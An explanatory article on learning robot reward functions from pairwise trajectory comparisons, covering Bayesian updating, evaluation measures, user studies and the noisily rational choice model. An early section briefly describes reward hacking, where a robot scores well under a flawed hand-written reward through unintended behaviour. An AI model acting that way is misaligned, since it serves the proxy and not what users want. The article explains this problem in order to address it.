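# Learning reward functions from pairwise trajectory comparisons: why comparisons are easy for users but carry little information

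## Learning what a user wants from choices between two trajectories

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods in robotics for learning how a person wants a robot to behave. The robot shows the person two ways of doing a task, and the person picks the better one. From a number of these choices, the robot estimates the person's reward function, a rule that gives every possible behaviour a score, with higher scores for behaviour the person prefers. Planning software can then search for the behaviour with the highest score. For example, a self-driving car with a good estimate of its passenger's reward function can work out when to overtake and how much room to leave, even on roads that did not appear in the comparisons.

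### Why the reward function has to come from the user

Many engineers write reward functions by hand, with mixed results. Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) drew up eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published ones for autonomous driving, and found pervasive problems. One common cause is that designers write with particular situations in mind. A reward that counts only speed and collisions may produce decent driving on an empty motorway but dangerous driving outside a school. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) describes the general pattern, in which the written reward misses something that becomes important in a new situation and the robot scores well through behaviour nobody intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) addresses this problem by treating the designer's reward as a possibly wrong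 proxy from which the robot should infer the true reward.

Better engineering would not settle who should choose the reward function. Basu and colleagues hold that the end-user should decide what the robot optimizes. Two passengers can disagree about how closely to follow a lorry without either being mistaken, and the engineer cannot know in advance which of them will be in the car.

Users are no better than engineers at writing formulas, though, so the robot needs another way to learn what they want. Users can demonstrate a task by steering the robot through it, but Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people find this hard when the robot is an arm with many joints or the manoeuvre is aggressive. They note that people also find it hard to say how much numerical reward a behaviour deserves. The robot can ask for a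 comparison instead. In an example from Sadigh (2017), *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the robot shows someone two driving manoeuvres and asks whether the first is more or less safe than the second, rather than asking for a safety rating from 1 to 10.

### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory, written ξ, is a finite sequence of robot states and actions, which the user sees as a motion or a video. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory. For driving, Basu and colleagues used seven, among them closeness to the centre of the lane, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, and speed. The list of feature values for a trajectory is Φ(ξ), and its reward is the weighted sum

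R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙΦₙ(ξ).

The reward weights w measure how much each feature counts for this user, and a negative weight means that she wants less of it. The designer supplies the features, so only the weights remain to learn. Because the reward is linear in the features, no weight on "speed" can express a preference for moderate speed; the designer would have to include a feature such as "closeness to 100 km/h". *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library for these methods, describes linearity as a common assumption that keeps the computation tractable.

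A simple example is a car with two features, speed and distance to the nearest other car, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights, w₁ for speed and w₂ for distance, form an arrow in the plane. Doubling both weights doubles every reward but leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged, so only the arrow's direction matters for a user who never errs. Its length matters once users make mistakes, because the size of a reward difference then affects how often they choose wrongly. Ignoring length, each possible user is a point on a circle. A user at 0° cares only about going fast, one at 90° only about keeping clear of other cars, and one at 180° only about going slowly. In this example, the actual user is at 60°, with weights of about (0.50, 0.87), so she likes speed but likes distance from other cars more.

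### One round of questioning

The robot is not given the 60° angle. It starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible reward weights. With no prior information, the belief is uniform around the circle. One round then goes as follows.

In a comparison, the robot shows the user two trajectories and asks which she prefers. In the first, the car overtakes (speed 0.9, distance 0.3). In the second, it stays behind and follows (speed 0.4, distance 0.8). Under the user's true weights, overtaking earns a reward of 0.71 and following earns 0.89. She picks following, which has the higher reward by Δ = 0.18.

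Overtaking is 0.5 better on speed and 0.5 worse on distance, so anyone who puts more weight on speed than on distance would have chosen it. The user chose following, which rules out those weights. The boundary, w₁ = w₂, is a straight line through the centre of the circle that crosses it at 45° and 225°. Only the half of the circle from 45° to 225° remains. Some of the directions in it look odd, such as 180°, which describes someone who wants to go slowly and doesn't care about distance. It remains because following is the slower trajectory.

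Any other pair of trajectories with different features would also split the circle in half, because the weights that rate the two equally form a line through the centre. With more features, one error-free answer still rules out half of the possible weights, leaving what Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls a half-space.

Real users slip, so the robot lowers the probability of the losing half instead of deleting it. Bayes' rule gives the update:

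new belief in w ∝ P(answer | question, w) × old belief in w.

The middle term is the probability that a user with weights w would give the answer the robot received. Zhao (2024), in *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI*, a university lecture, works through an example with six candidate weight vectors, each starting with probability 1/6. The same method works for the car, with candidates at 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°. Following is the better trajectory for the candidates at 60°, 120° and 180°. If users never err, a choice of following raises these three to 1/3 each and lowers the others to zero. If every user picks the better trajectory nine times in ten, the three rise only to 0.30 each and the others fall to 0.033 each, so a later answer can still raise them. The fixed nine-in-ten rate is a simplification. The usual assumption is that users are noisily rational, meaning they err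 more often when the two rewards are close.

The robot's second question should use a pair that splits the remaining directions evenly, so that either answer rules out half of them. Repeating the first pair would rule out none if the user makes no errors, because all the remaining directions imply the same answer. Suppose one trajectory scores 0.7 on both speed and distance from other cars, and the other scores 0.4 on both. The user picks the first, which leaves directions from 45° to 135°. In the third question, the trajectories differ only in speed. She picks the faster one, which leaves 45° to 90°. Sadigh and colleagues automated the choice of question with a rule called volume removal, which looks for the question expected to rule out the largest share of the candidate weights. The questioning ends when the user loses patience or the researchers run out of budget. In the study by Basu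 and colleagues, each participant answered 20 plain comparisons.

### How to tell whether the robot has learned

In a simulation the researcher invents the user, so the true weights are available for checking. The most common check is cosine similarity, which some papers call alignment. It is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights w′ and the true weights w:

cosine similarity = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖).

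The cosine similarity between the learned and true weight vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The other main check is regret, the reward that the user loses because the robot learned imperfectly. It is the reward of the best possible trajectory minus the reward of the trajectory the robot plans with its learned weights, both scored with the true weights.

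The two can move quite differently. Suppose the robot takes the midpoint of the surviving arc as its estimate after each of the three answers above. It then drives on a new road with three possible trajectories: overtaking and following, as before, and crawling (speed 0.1, distance 0.9).

| Answers so far | Surviving directions | Estimate | Cosine similarity | Robot's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
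| 1 | 45° to 225° | 135° | 0.26 | crawling | 0.06 |
| 2 | 45° to 135° | 90° | 0.87 | crawling | 0.06 |
| 3 | 45° to 90° | 67.5° | 0.99 | following | 0 |

The second answer greatly improves the cosine similarity, but the passenger notices no difference. The driving is fixed only after the third answer, which adds little to the cosine similarity and leaves the estimate 7.5° off.

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows that cosine similarity can be a poor guide to regret, and not only in small examples. In one simulation, a mobile robot had two features, path length and jerkiness, and the user weighed them equally. Two wrong estimates, one leaning towards each feature, both had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true weights. Their regrets were 0.08 and 0.52 in one planning problem, but 0.17 and 0 after the goal moved. Regret therefore has its own weakness, since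 a value measured in one environment may not carry over to another. Over 1,000 random pairings of user and problem in each of three robot tasks, the average correlation between cosine similarity and the share of the best possible reward that the robot collected was only 0.41 to 0.45. However, the estimates were drawn at random, not produced by a learning method, and many were far from the truth. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence of how the measures behave late in learning, when the estimates are close.

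They also prove that the reward lost can be arbitrarily large at any cosine similarity below 1, but this requires features with no upper limit. If all features run from 0 to 1 and both weight vectors have length 1, a short calculation shows that regret is at most the distance between the two weight vectors times the distance between the two trajectories' feature lists. For the last row of the table, this limits regret to about 0.19 on any road. A high cosine similarity is therefore some reassurance in a well-scaled problem, though a loss of 0.19 would still be noticeable to a passenger whose best available trajectory is worth 0.89.

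Other measures evaluate a learned reward function by the behaviour it implies. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) checks, among other things, whether the learned reward assigns the same probabilities to comparison answers as the true reward, and whether it ranks trajectories in the same order.

When the user is a real person, there are no true weights to check the learned reward function against, so the user is the best judge of it. Basu and colleagues showed participants how a car would drive under each of two learned reward functions in ten new simulated environments, and asked which they preferred. Participants also rated statements such as whether they would like to ride in the car. This kind of test comes closest to measuring whether a method has learned what the user wants. It is also slow and expensive, which is one reason so much of the evidence about learning speed comes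 from simulated users, whose mistakes follow whatever model the researcher chose.

### The 2017 method and the argument about speed

Sadigh and colleagues built on earlier work on learning from comparisons in label ranking by having the robot construct its own questions. Each question compared continuous trajectories that were physically possible for the car, in traffic with other moving agents. They proved a bound on the number of questions needed, and in a driving simulation their method reached the desired reward faster than versions that did not choose or construct their questions. A year later, Basu and colleagues described the method's lasting trade-off, writing that comparisons are much easier for users than demonstrations but "far less informative". They assumed both claims without testing them, since no participant in their study gave a demonstration.

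Spelled out, the case against relying on comparisons alone has four premises.

1. Comparisons are easy to answer.
2. An answer carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down: whichever the user prefers, the robot learns one bit at best. In the six-candidate example, an error-free answer halved the field from six to three, which is exactly one bit.
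3. Human error lowers that figure. With the nine-in-ten user the same answer is worth about 0.53 bits.
4. A reward function takes many bits to specify. Even on the circle, narrowing the direction to within one degree takes log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits, and seven features need far more.

Learning from comparisons alone is slow. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls the approach "very inefficient" because it tries to learn a continuous function of many dimensions from binary answers.

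The second premise is arithmetic. The first and third are claims about people, and they are connected because people presumably often give wrong answers to questions they find hard. The fourth depends on how precisely the robot must estimate the weights. The table gives some reason to doubt it, since three answers were enough for faultless driving on that one road. The argument also measures "slow" by the number of questions rather than by the user's time and effort, and twenty quick answers may take less of both than one laborious demonstration with a robot arm.

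## What makes a comparison easy, and when it is not

Calling comparisons easy can mean that they take little time, take little mental effort, require no special skill or equipment, or are rarely answered incorrectly. A task is often easy in some of these senses but not others. An experienced driver can demonstrate her commute with little thought, but she needed years of practice to be able to do so. Someone who clicks at random answers quickly and effortlessly, but those answers give the robot no information about what the person prefers.

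Researchers can measure time with a clock and skill by counting failed attempts. For mental effort, many use the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's workload along six dimensions, such as mental demand, physical demand and frustration. Errors are the hardest to measure because a preference question has no known correct answer. A researcher can write a reward function and count the answers that disagree with it, but a disagreement is not always a mistake. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short segments of robot behaviour and could see each segment's coded reward as a guide for ambiguous pairs. For those pairs, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower reward, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy. Researchers can also repeat a question later to see whether the answer changes, but this misses people who make the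 same mistake twice.

### Why demonstrations, corrections and scores are hard

Researchers usually argue for comparisons by pointing to problems with the alternatives. Bıyık and colleagues write that physical corrections can be unsafe and that ratings demand more mental effort from users than comparisons do, but they report no measurements of either. The claim about mental effort is still common. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) repeats it for two richer kinds of answer, sorting items into ordered categories and improving a proposed solution.

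The claim that demonstrations take skill has better support. In the user study in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), participants failed at least five times on average while giving ten successful demonstrations. Corrections also take skill, because the user has to decide when to start and stop correcting the robot. Non-experts in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks* (2025) found this hard and tended to keep correcting until the end of the task. A robot that learns from the whole correction may then change parts of the motion that the user did not object to.

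A comparison may look easy when the alternative is demonstrating the task through an awkward remote control, and less easy when the equipment is good. *DexDirect* (2026) compared moving a robot's arm directly by hand with two systems for steering it remotely. The average workload rating was 2.01 for moving the arm by hand, against 3.08 and 3.81 for the remote systems. Moving the arm by hand took more physical effort, but operators did not have to translate their own movements into the robot's.

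Driving largely avoids the problem of skill, since many adults can already steer a car, but people may not want a car that drives as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove a 9.6-mile track and, in a later session, rode as a passenger through some of the same situations in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers didn't tell the students that one style was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the driving. After each ride, the students rated how much they would like that style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own.

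On average, the students preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks. Most did not realise this. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify the style that actually was closest. One student, shown their own driving, remarked that the car left more room than they would have.

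A demonstration can therefore be effortless and accurate but still teach the robot the wrong reward function. The size of the effect is less certain. The students chose among only four styles, and the simulator did not move, which may have dulled their sense of speed. When the four tasks were analyzed separately, the difference was significant on only two. The students also gave ratings, not pairwise choices. The study supports asking people to judge driving from the passenger seat, but judging was slow. Two of the tasks lasted about four minutes per style, so comparing two styles on one of them would take about eight minutes.

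Numerical scores are quick to enter, but they require a stable personal scale. Suppose the passenger gives her first ride 8 out of 10, and each of the next three rides is clearly better than the last. She runs out of numbers, so she has to score the good rides too close together or change what an 8 means. If she changes it, the robot will treat a ride she scored 8 before the change and one she scored 8 after it as equally good, when she does not. A comparison avoids this problem because she judges the two trajectories only against each other.

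It is less clear that people find scoring difficult. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated segments of trajectories, and their NASA-TLX answers suggest that they generally did not find it hard. However, they used the rating categories unevenly, and some put only one trajectory into certain categories. Their scales may have been unstable, or few of the trajectories may have been very good or very bad.

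### Seven experiments on comparing and scoring

The best direct evidence on comparing versus scoring comes from *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh et al., 2014), which reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid crowd-work site. Each experiment had 100 subjects, randomly assigned to compare or to score. The scorers entered a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. The comparers saw the same items in pairs and chose the item with the larger value.

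To evaluate both groups the same way, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons. If a scorer entered 900 km for one pair of cities and 700 km for the next, that counted as choosing the first pair. A tie counted as half an error.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
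| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks, but the size of the advantage varied widely. For distances, comparing cut the error rate by almost two thirds. For taglines, the difference was two percentage points, which may be chance. Comparisons can also be fast but inaccurate. In the spelling task, people who compared took about a quarter as long but were wrong 40% of the time, and guessing would have given an error rate of 50%.

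The times in the table are medians for the whole task. Comparers may have given fewer answers than scorers because they saw the items in pairs, so the time saved per answer could be smaller than the table suggests. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" for those two tasks means the rate at which subjects disagreed with one another, which includes differences of taste. These two tasks are the most like judging a robot, and they show two of the smaller gains in accuracy.

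These results seem to contradict the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about the quantity that produced the data. Sorting a list of scores turns it into comparisons, so it seems that scores must be at least as informative as comparisons.

The argument would hold if people compared two items by scoring each one and checking which score was higher. Shah and colleagues conclude from their results that people do not do this. Someone may be sure that Rome is farther from Oslo than from Paris without knowing either distance in kilometres. The theorem does not apply to such a comparison because it is a separate judgement, not one computed from scores.

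Suppose one distance is 100 km longer than another, and a person's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 100 km. The difference between her two estimates has a standard deviation of about 141 km, so she puts the distances in the wrong order 24% of the time. If she can judge the difference directly with a standard deviation of 70 km, she gets the order wrong only 8% of the time. These mistakes come from errors that vary between estimates, including drift in her personal scale. A constant bias, such as overestimating every distance by 200 km, would not change the order.

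Unlike comparisons, scores indicate how far apart two items are, so comparisons are better only when their answers are sufficiently less noisy. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) derives this condition mathematically.

None of the seven tasks involved a robot. Several used pictures that a subject could take in at a glance, and five of the tasks had correct answers. A person usually has to watch two videos to compare two trajectories, but only one to score a single trajectory.

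### When demonstrating is easier than comparing

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested comparisons against three other kinds of feedback, including demonstrations. Half of their 144 online participants worked on a simulated lunar lander, and half on captions for photographs. In the lander task, participants flew the craft with the keyboard, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a video of a landing, chose the better of two videos, and marked the best part of a video with a slider. They answered five questions of each kind, in an order that varied between participants.

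Participants took significantly longer to compare two videos than to fly the lander or give a single video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they were less confident in their answers when comparing. They also rated comparing as more mentally demanding than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but their effort ratings for comparing and flying did not differ significantly. When they ranked the four methods at the end, flying came first, comparing second, and marking the best part of a video last. Participants also found marking the most frustrating.

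The researchers also measured effort indirectly, by having participants press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. A slow reaction suggests that the main task is taking up more attention. In the lander task, the only significant difference was that participants reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Demonstrations may therefore take more attention than people notice, but the test did not show that comparisons take less.

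The results for captions were different. Choosing between two captions took about as long as typing one, and participants preferred choosing, although they were more confident in captions they had typed themselves. The length of the videos probably explains part of the difference, because watching two landings takes about twice as long as watching one, while reading two captions takes only a moment.

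Koppol and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the idea that comparisons are friendlier to users because they require less input. This is strong evidence against a general rule but weaker evidence about robots, because a lander with four controls is a simple video game, while a robot arm may have seven joints. The study also measured how confident people felt and how long they took, but not whether their answers were right.

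With physical robots, comparisons most clearly reduce physical effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared NASA-TLX ratings from people who answered comparisons with ratings from an earlier study in which people gave demonstrations by moving a robot by hand. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100. The study found no evidence that comparisons took more mental effort, but it did not show that they took less. The two groups were small and came from separate studies, so differences between the people or the tasks could hide a real difference in mental effort.

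Comparisons may also save users little mental effort. Participants who guided a robot by hand in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) generally reported a low workload, perhaps because they had no time limit and received no explicit feedback on their performance. But a user with limited strength or movement might be able to teach the robot only if the physical work is removed.

### What makes a particular comparison hard

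The passenger from the car example, whose weights are 0.50 for speed and 0.87 for distance from other cars, would find some pairs of trajectories much harder to compare than others. She has no trouble when one trajectory is clearly better on both features. If the trajectories differ only by 0.02 in speed, she may not see any difference. If one is 0.50 better on speed and 0.29 worse on distance, she can easily see the difference, but the two rewards are almost equal, so she has to think hard about which she prefers. Slowing down the video would help her see the difference in speed in the second case but would do little to help her decide in the third.

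The robot can make comparisons harder by the questions it chooses. Bıyık and colleagues note that volume removal often produces pairs of very similar trajectories. In *CRED* (2026), participants who judged pairs from three methods rated one method's pairs 6.0 out of 7 for ease and the other two methods' pairs 4.5 and 5.0.

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, studied how people cope with such questions. They asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated robot arm picked up a can and put it in a bin, then interviewed them. The session took about 15 minutes on average. Three kinds of difficulty emerged.

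Many participants did not know at first what they wanted. One thought the robot must never knock over a can, because he assumed it could not pick up a fallen one. After seeing the robot pick one up, he gave collisions a lower priority. Others could not tell whether a path was long because they did not know how long paths usually were. The robot's learning method assumes fixed reward weights, but here the early and late answers reflected different weights.

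Most participants also ranked their criteria, with safety or efficiency at the top, and turned to lesser ones when the main criteria did not separate the videos. Someone who looks at collisions first may never consider smoothness, but in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in smoothness can make up for a collision. The robot can imitate such a person only by giving collisions a very large weight.

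Participants also missed details. One overlooked a slight collision between the can and the table. Some features, such as the robot's grip force or power consumption, do not show up on video at all, though participants said they would consider them if they had the information. If a user cares about force but cannot see it, her answers will not depend on it, and the robot may wrongly infer that she is indifferent to it.

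The last difficulty was boredom. Several participants tired of watching similar videos of the same simple task, and one called it "incredibly tedious". Longer videos would presumably be worse, since the viewer also has to remember the start of one trajectory while watching the end of another. Lyu and colleagues excluded human demonstrations longer than eight seconds, so their participants had an easier task than someone comparing two four-minute drives.

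### How much a better interface helps

Lyu and colleagues then built an interface to reduce these difficulties. It begins with pairs that differ widely, so users see the range of possible behaviour early. Buttons let the user replay key moments, such as a collision or the release of the can, and charts show when a trajectory has an unusual value on some feature. The system occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then suggests a break if the user's answer has changed or praises her if it hasn't.

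In a test of the interface, half of 42 new participants used it and the other half used a plain version with two videos and a progress bar. Each participant compared 105 different pairs and, without warning, saw 10 of them again.

| Measure | Plain interface | New interface | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% | yes |
| Total time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | yes |
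| Mental challenge (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | no |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | no |
| Ease of the process (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 5.33 | no |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | yes |

With the plain interface, people found the process fairly easy and felt fairly confident, but they changed their answer on about one in five repeated pairs. With the new interface, people changed their answers about half as often but took 39% longer.

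The figures for repeated pairs allow a rough estimate of how often people err. Suppose a person has a usual answer to each pair and departs from it with probability e, independently each time. If she sees the same pair twice, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If e is the same for every pair, a 21% rate of changed answers implies e is about 12%. If she instead guesses on some pairs and never errs on the rest, she must guess on 42% of them, for an average error rate of 21%. The true error rate is probably between these figures. The same calculation gives 6% to 11% for the new interface. This estimate ignores the option of calling two trajectories equal and any mistake that a person makes both times.

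Mistakes of that last kind were probably common. In interviews, 18 of the 21 people with the plain interface said they had not noticed power consumption, 14 had not noticed contact force, and 7 had not noticed speed. Nobody had missed collisions. Someone who overlooks speed in every comparison would still look consistent.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that participants were overconfident. That is plausible, but some changed answers may have concerned pairs that the person liked almost equally, where a change matters little and general confidence would be reasonable. The study also does not show which part of the interface helped, because the researchers tested the replay buttons, the order of the pairs and the messages together. The messages alone may have made people more careful. The researchers also did not train a reward function on the answers, so they could not check whether greater consistency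 led to a better robot.

### The effort of many questions

The total effort of teaching a robot depends on both the effort per question and the number of questions. With the plain interface, participants took about 12 seconds per pair. At that pace, 20 comparisons take four minutes, and the 115 in the study took over 22. Comparing every possible pair among the study's 30 trajectories would take 435 questions and about 85 minutes. Even with the new interface, many participants felt overwhelmed by the number of pairs and wanted fewer, although they rated the process as easy. The robot's computing time can add to the total. Bıyık and colleagues point out that computing a new question after every answer takes significant time, and that preparing questions in batches shortens the wait but increases the number of questions needed.

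Users can sometimes give preferences faster by comparing groups of behaviours than by comparing pairs. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten expert users spent 21 minutes with a standard pairwise interface and 21 minutes with a groupwise one. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the groupwise interface, and in seven of the ten sessions those preferences produced the better robot policy. The sample was small, and people new to the task might find groups harder to handle.

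A demonstration takes the user longer than a comparison, though not always by much. Suppose each attempt takes one minute and five attempts fail for every ten that succeed. A usable demonstration then takes 90 seconds on average, as long as seven or eight comparisons at 12 seconds each. Comparisons save the user time only if the robot can learn as much from seven or fewer of them as from one demonstration.

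## The noisily rational user

The user in the six-candidate example answers correctly nine times in ten, whatever the question. Real people seldom prefer a crash to a smooth ride, but their answers vary more when both rides are smooth. The noisily rational model represents this difference with a formula for the probability of each answer.

### The formula and where it comes from

Let Δ be the reward of the first trajectory minus that of the second, under the user's true weights. The model is

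P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliable the user is. At β = 0 she answers at random, and as β grows her error rate approaches zero. With Δ = 1, she picks the better trajectory 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

In the first question from the car example, the reward for following was 0.18 higher than for overtaking. The passenger answers correctly 55% of the time at β = 1 and 71% at β = 5, and β must be about 12 for her to be right 90% of the time. In the second question, one trajectory was better on both speed and distance, and Δ was 0.41. At β = 12, she answers this question incorrectly less than 1% of the time.

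The formula follows from a simple account of how errors arise. Suppose the user's impression of each trajectory is β times its reward plus a random error, and she picks the trajectory that makes the better impression. The two errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of an error below x is exp(−e^(−x)). If the error on the first trajectory is x, the first wins whenever the error on the second is below x + βΔ, which has probability exp(−e^(−x−βΔ)). Averaging over x with the Gumbel density e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)) gives

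P(first preferred) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)(1 + e^(−βΔ))) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral from zero to infinity of exp(−t(1 + e^(−βΔ))), which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)). Anything that raises both impressions equally, such as a good mood, cancels out.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea of noisy impressions in 1927, with normally distributed errors. The earlier calculation about distances between cities used his version. If each error has standard deviation σ, the probability of preferring the first option is Φ(Δ / (σ√2)), where Φ here is the cumulative normal distribution. The two versions are hard to tell apart except on easy questions. The table sets σ so that they agree at βΔ = 1.

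| βΔ | Wrong answers, Gumbel errors | Wrong answers, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 37.9% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.10% |

In the last row, a mistake is about one-sixth as likely with Thurstone's normal errors, so a robot that assumes them will draw a stronger false conclusion from one careless click on an easy question.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the first version in 1952 by giving each item a positive strength and setting the probability of choosing it from a pair to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same rule from an axiom, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More* that if an option's strength is the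 exponential of its reward, Luce's rule becomes what roboticists call the Boltzmann model. For two options, this is the formula above.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the model without assuming a particular distribution of errors. It assumes only that a person's choices come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best available reward, and then takes the most random pattern of choices that meets this condition. A wider margin gives a lower β. This derivation makes the model a sensible default when a researcher knows roughly how well people choose but nothing about why they err, though it is not evidence that people choose this way.

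### What the answers can and cannot reveal

The formula contains β and the weights w only as a product, so doubling β and halving w leaves its predictions unchanged. Comparisons, however many, therefore can't distinguish a user who cares a great deal but judges carelessly from one who cares half as much but judges twice as carefully. By convention, researchers fix either β or the length of w.

A β from one paper therefore means little in another unless both use the same scale for features and weights. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that many researchers leave β out, which sets it to 1. In the car example, where features run from 0 to 1 and the weights have length 1, the largest possible Δ for the passenger is 1.37, between the best and worst possible drives. With β = 1 she would choose the worst drive over the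 best one time in five, which is implausible.

Adding a constant to the reward of every trajectory also leaves the answers unchanged, because Δ is a difference. This is harmless if the robot only has to rank whole trajectories. It can matter when the constant applies to each step and the task can end early, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step turns the penalty into a bonus, and the robot does best by never reaching the goal. If the user only compares clips of equal length, duration never differs between the two clips, so her answers fit both reward functions equally well and can't reveal the weight on duration.

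### Why some error is useful

A user who never errs reveals the order of the trajectories but not how much their rewards differ. Knox and colleagues prove that this can leave the robot unable to decide what to do. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. When comparing single outcomes, this user prefers the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The risky action is better on average only if the prize is above 10, so the robot can ask about these outcomes forever without learning which action to take.

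The user's errors reveal the relative sizes of the prize and the loss. With β = 0.1, a user prefers a prize of 11 to the safe outcome 75% of the time, but prefers the safe outcome to the loss only 73% of the time. From this difference, the robot can infer that the prize is larger than the loss without knowing β.

Estimating βΔ by repeating a question takes many answers. After n independent repeats, the standard error of the observed choice rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Measuring a rate of 73% to within 5 percentage points (one standard error) takes about 80 repeats. At 12 seconds each, that is 16 minutes, and it narrows βΔ only to between about 0.76 and 1.27. Telling 75% from 73% would take thousands of repeats. The method also fails if the user remembers her first answer and repeats it, because her 80 answers then carry no more information than one.

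A robot can often avoid this by asking better questions. In the car example, error-free answers were enough to narrow down the direction of the weights, because the robot could build pairs that traded speed against distance at different rates. In the gambling example, it could ask the user to compare the gamble itself with the safe outcome. Errors are most useful when the robot has only a few fixed options to show.

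### Letting the user answer "about equal"

When two trajectories seem equally good, a forced choice produces a coin toss that the robot then treats as a preference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, add a third answer, "about equal", building on a 1977 model by the management scientist K. Krishnan. The new parameter δ is the smallest difference that the user can perceive. With β = 1,

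P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − Δ)),

P(second) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + Δ)),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second).

The user names a winner only if her two impressions differ by more than δ. When δ = 0, she always names one, and the model reduces to the original formula. The next table uses δ = 1.

| Δ | First | Second | About equal | First, if she must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 46% | 50% |
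| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 95% |

At Δ = 1, offering a third answer cuts wrong choices from 27% to 12%, but it also replaces almost a third of the correct ones. Even when the rewards are identical, the user picks one trajectory more than half the time, because her impressions still vary.

The main simulations assumed δ = 1, but real users presumably differ. Bıyık and colleagues tested the effect of such differences by giving each simulated user a δ between 0 and 2. The robot learned faster when it was given δ, but the third answer still helped when the robot had to estimate δ along with the weights.

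### What happens after the trajectory ends

In the standard model, a user judges a trajectory only by its total reward. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Most people would surely prefer the second clip, but the first has the higher total reward, because the scrape is penalized and the coming crash lies outside the clip.

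Their alternative is to assume that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this quantity regret, but "shortfall" keeps it apart from the regret of a learned reward function. If V is the most reward that the robot could still collect from a given state, and chance plays no part in the robot's movements,

shortfall = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)].

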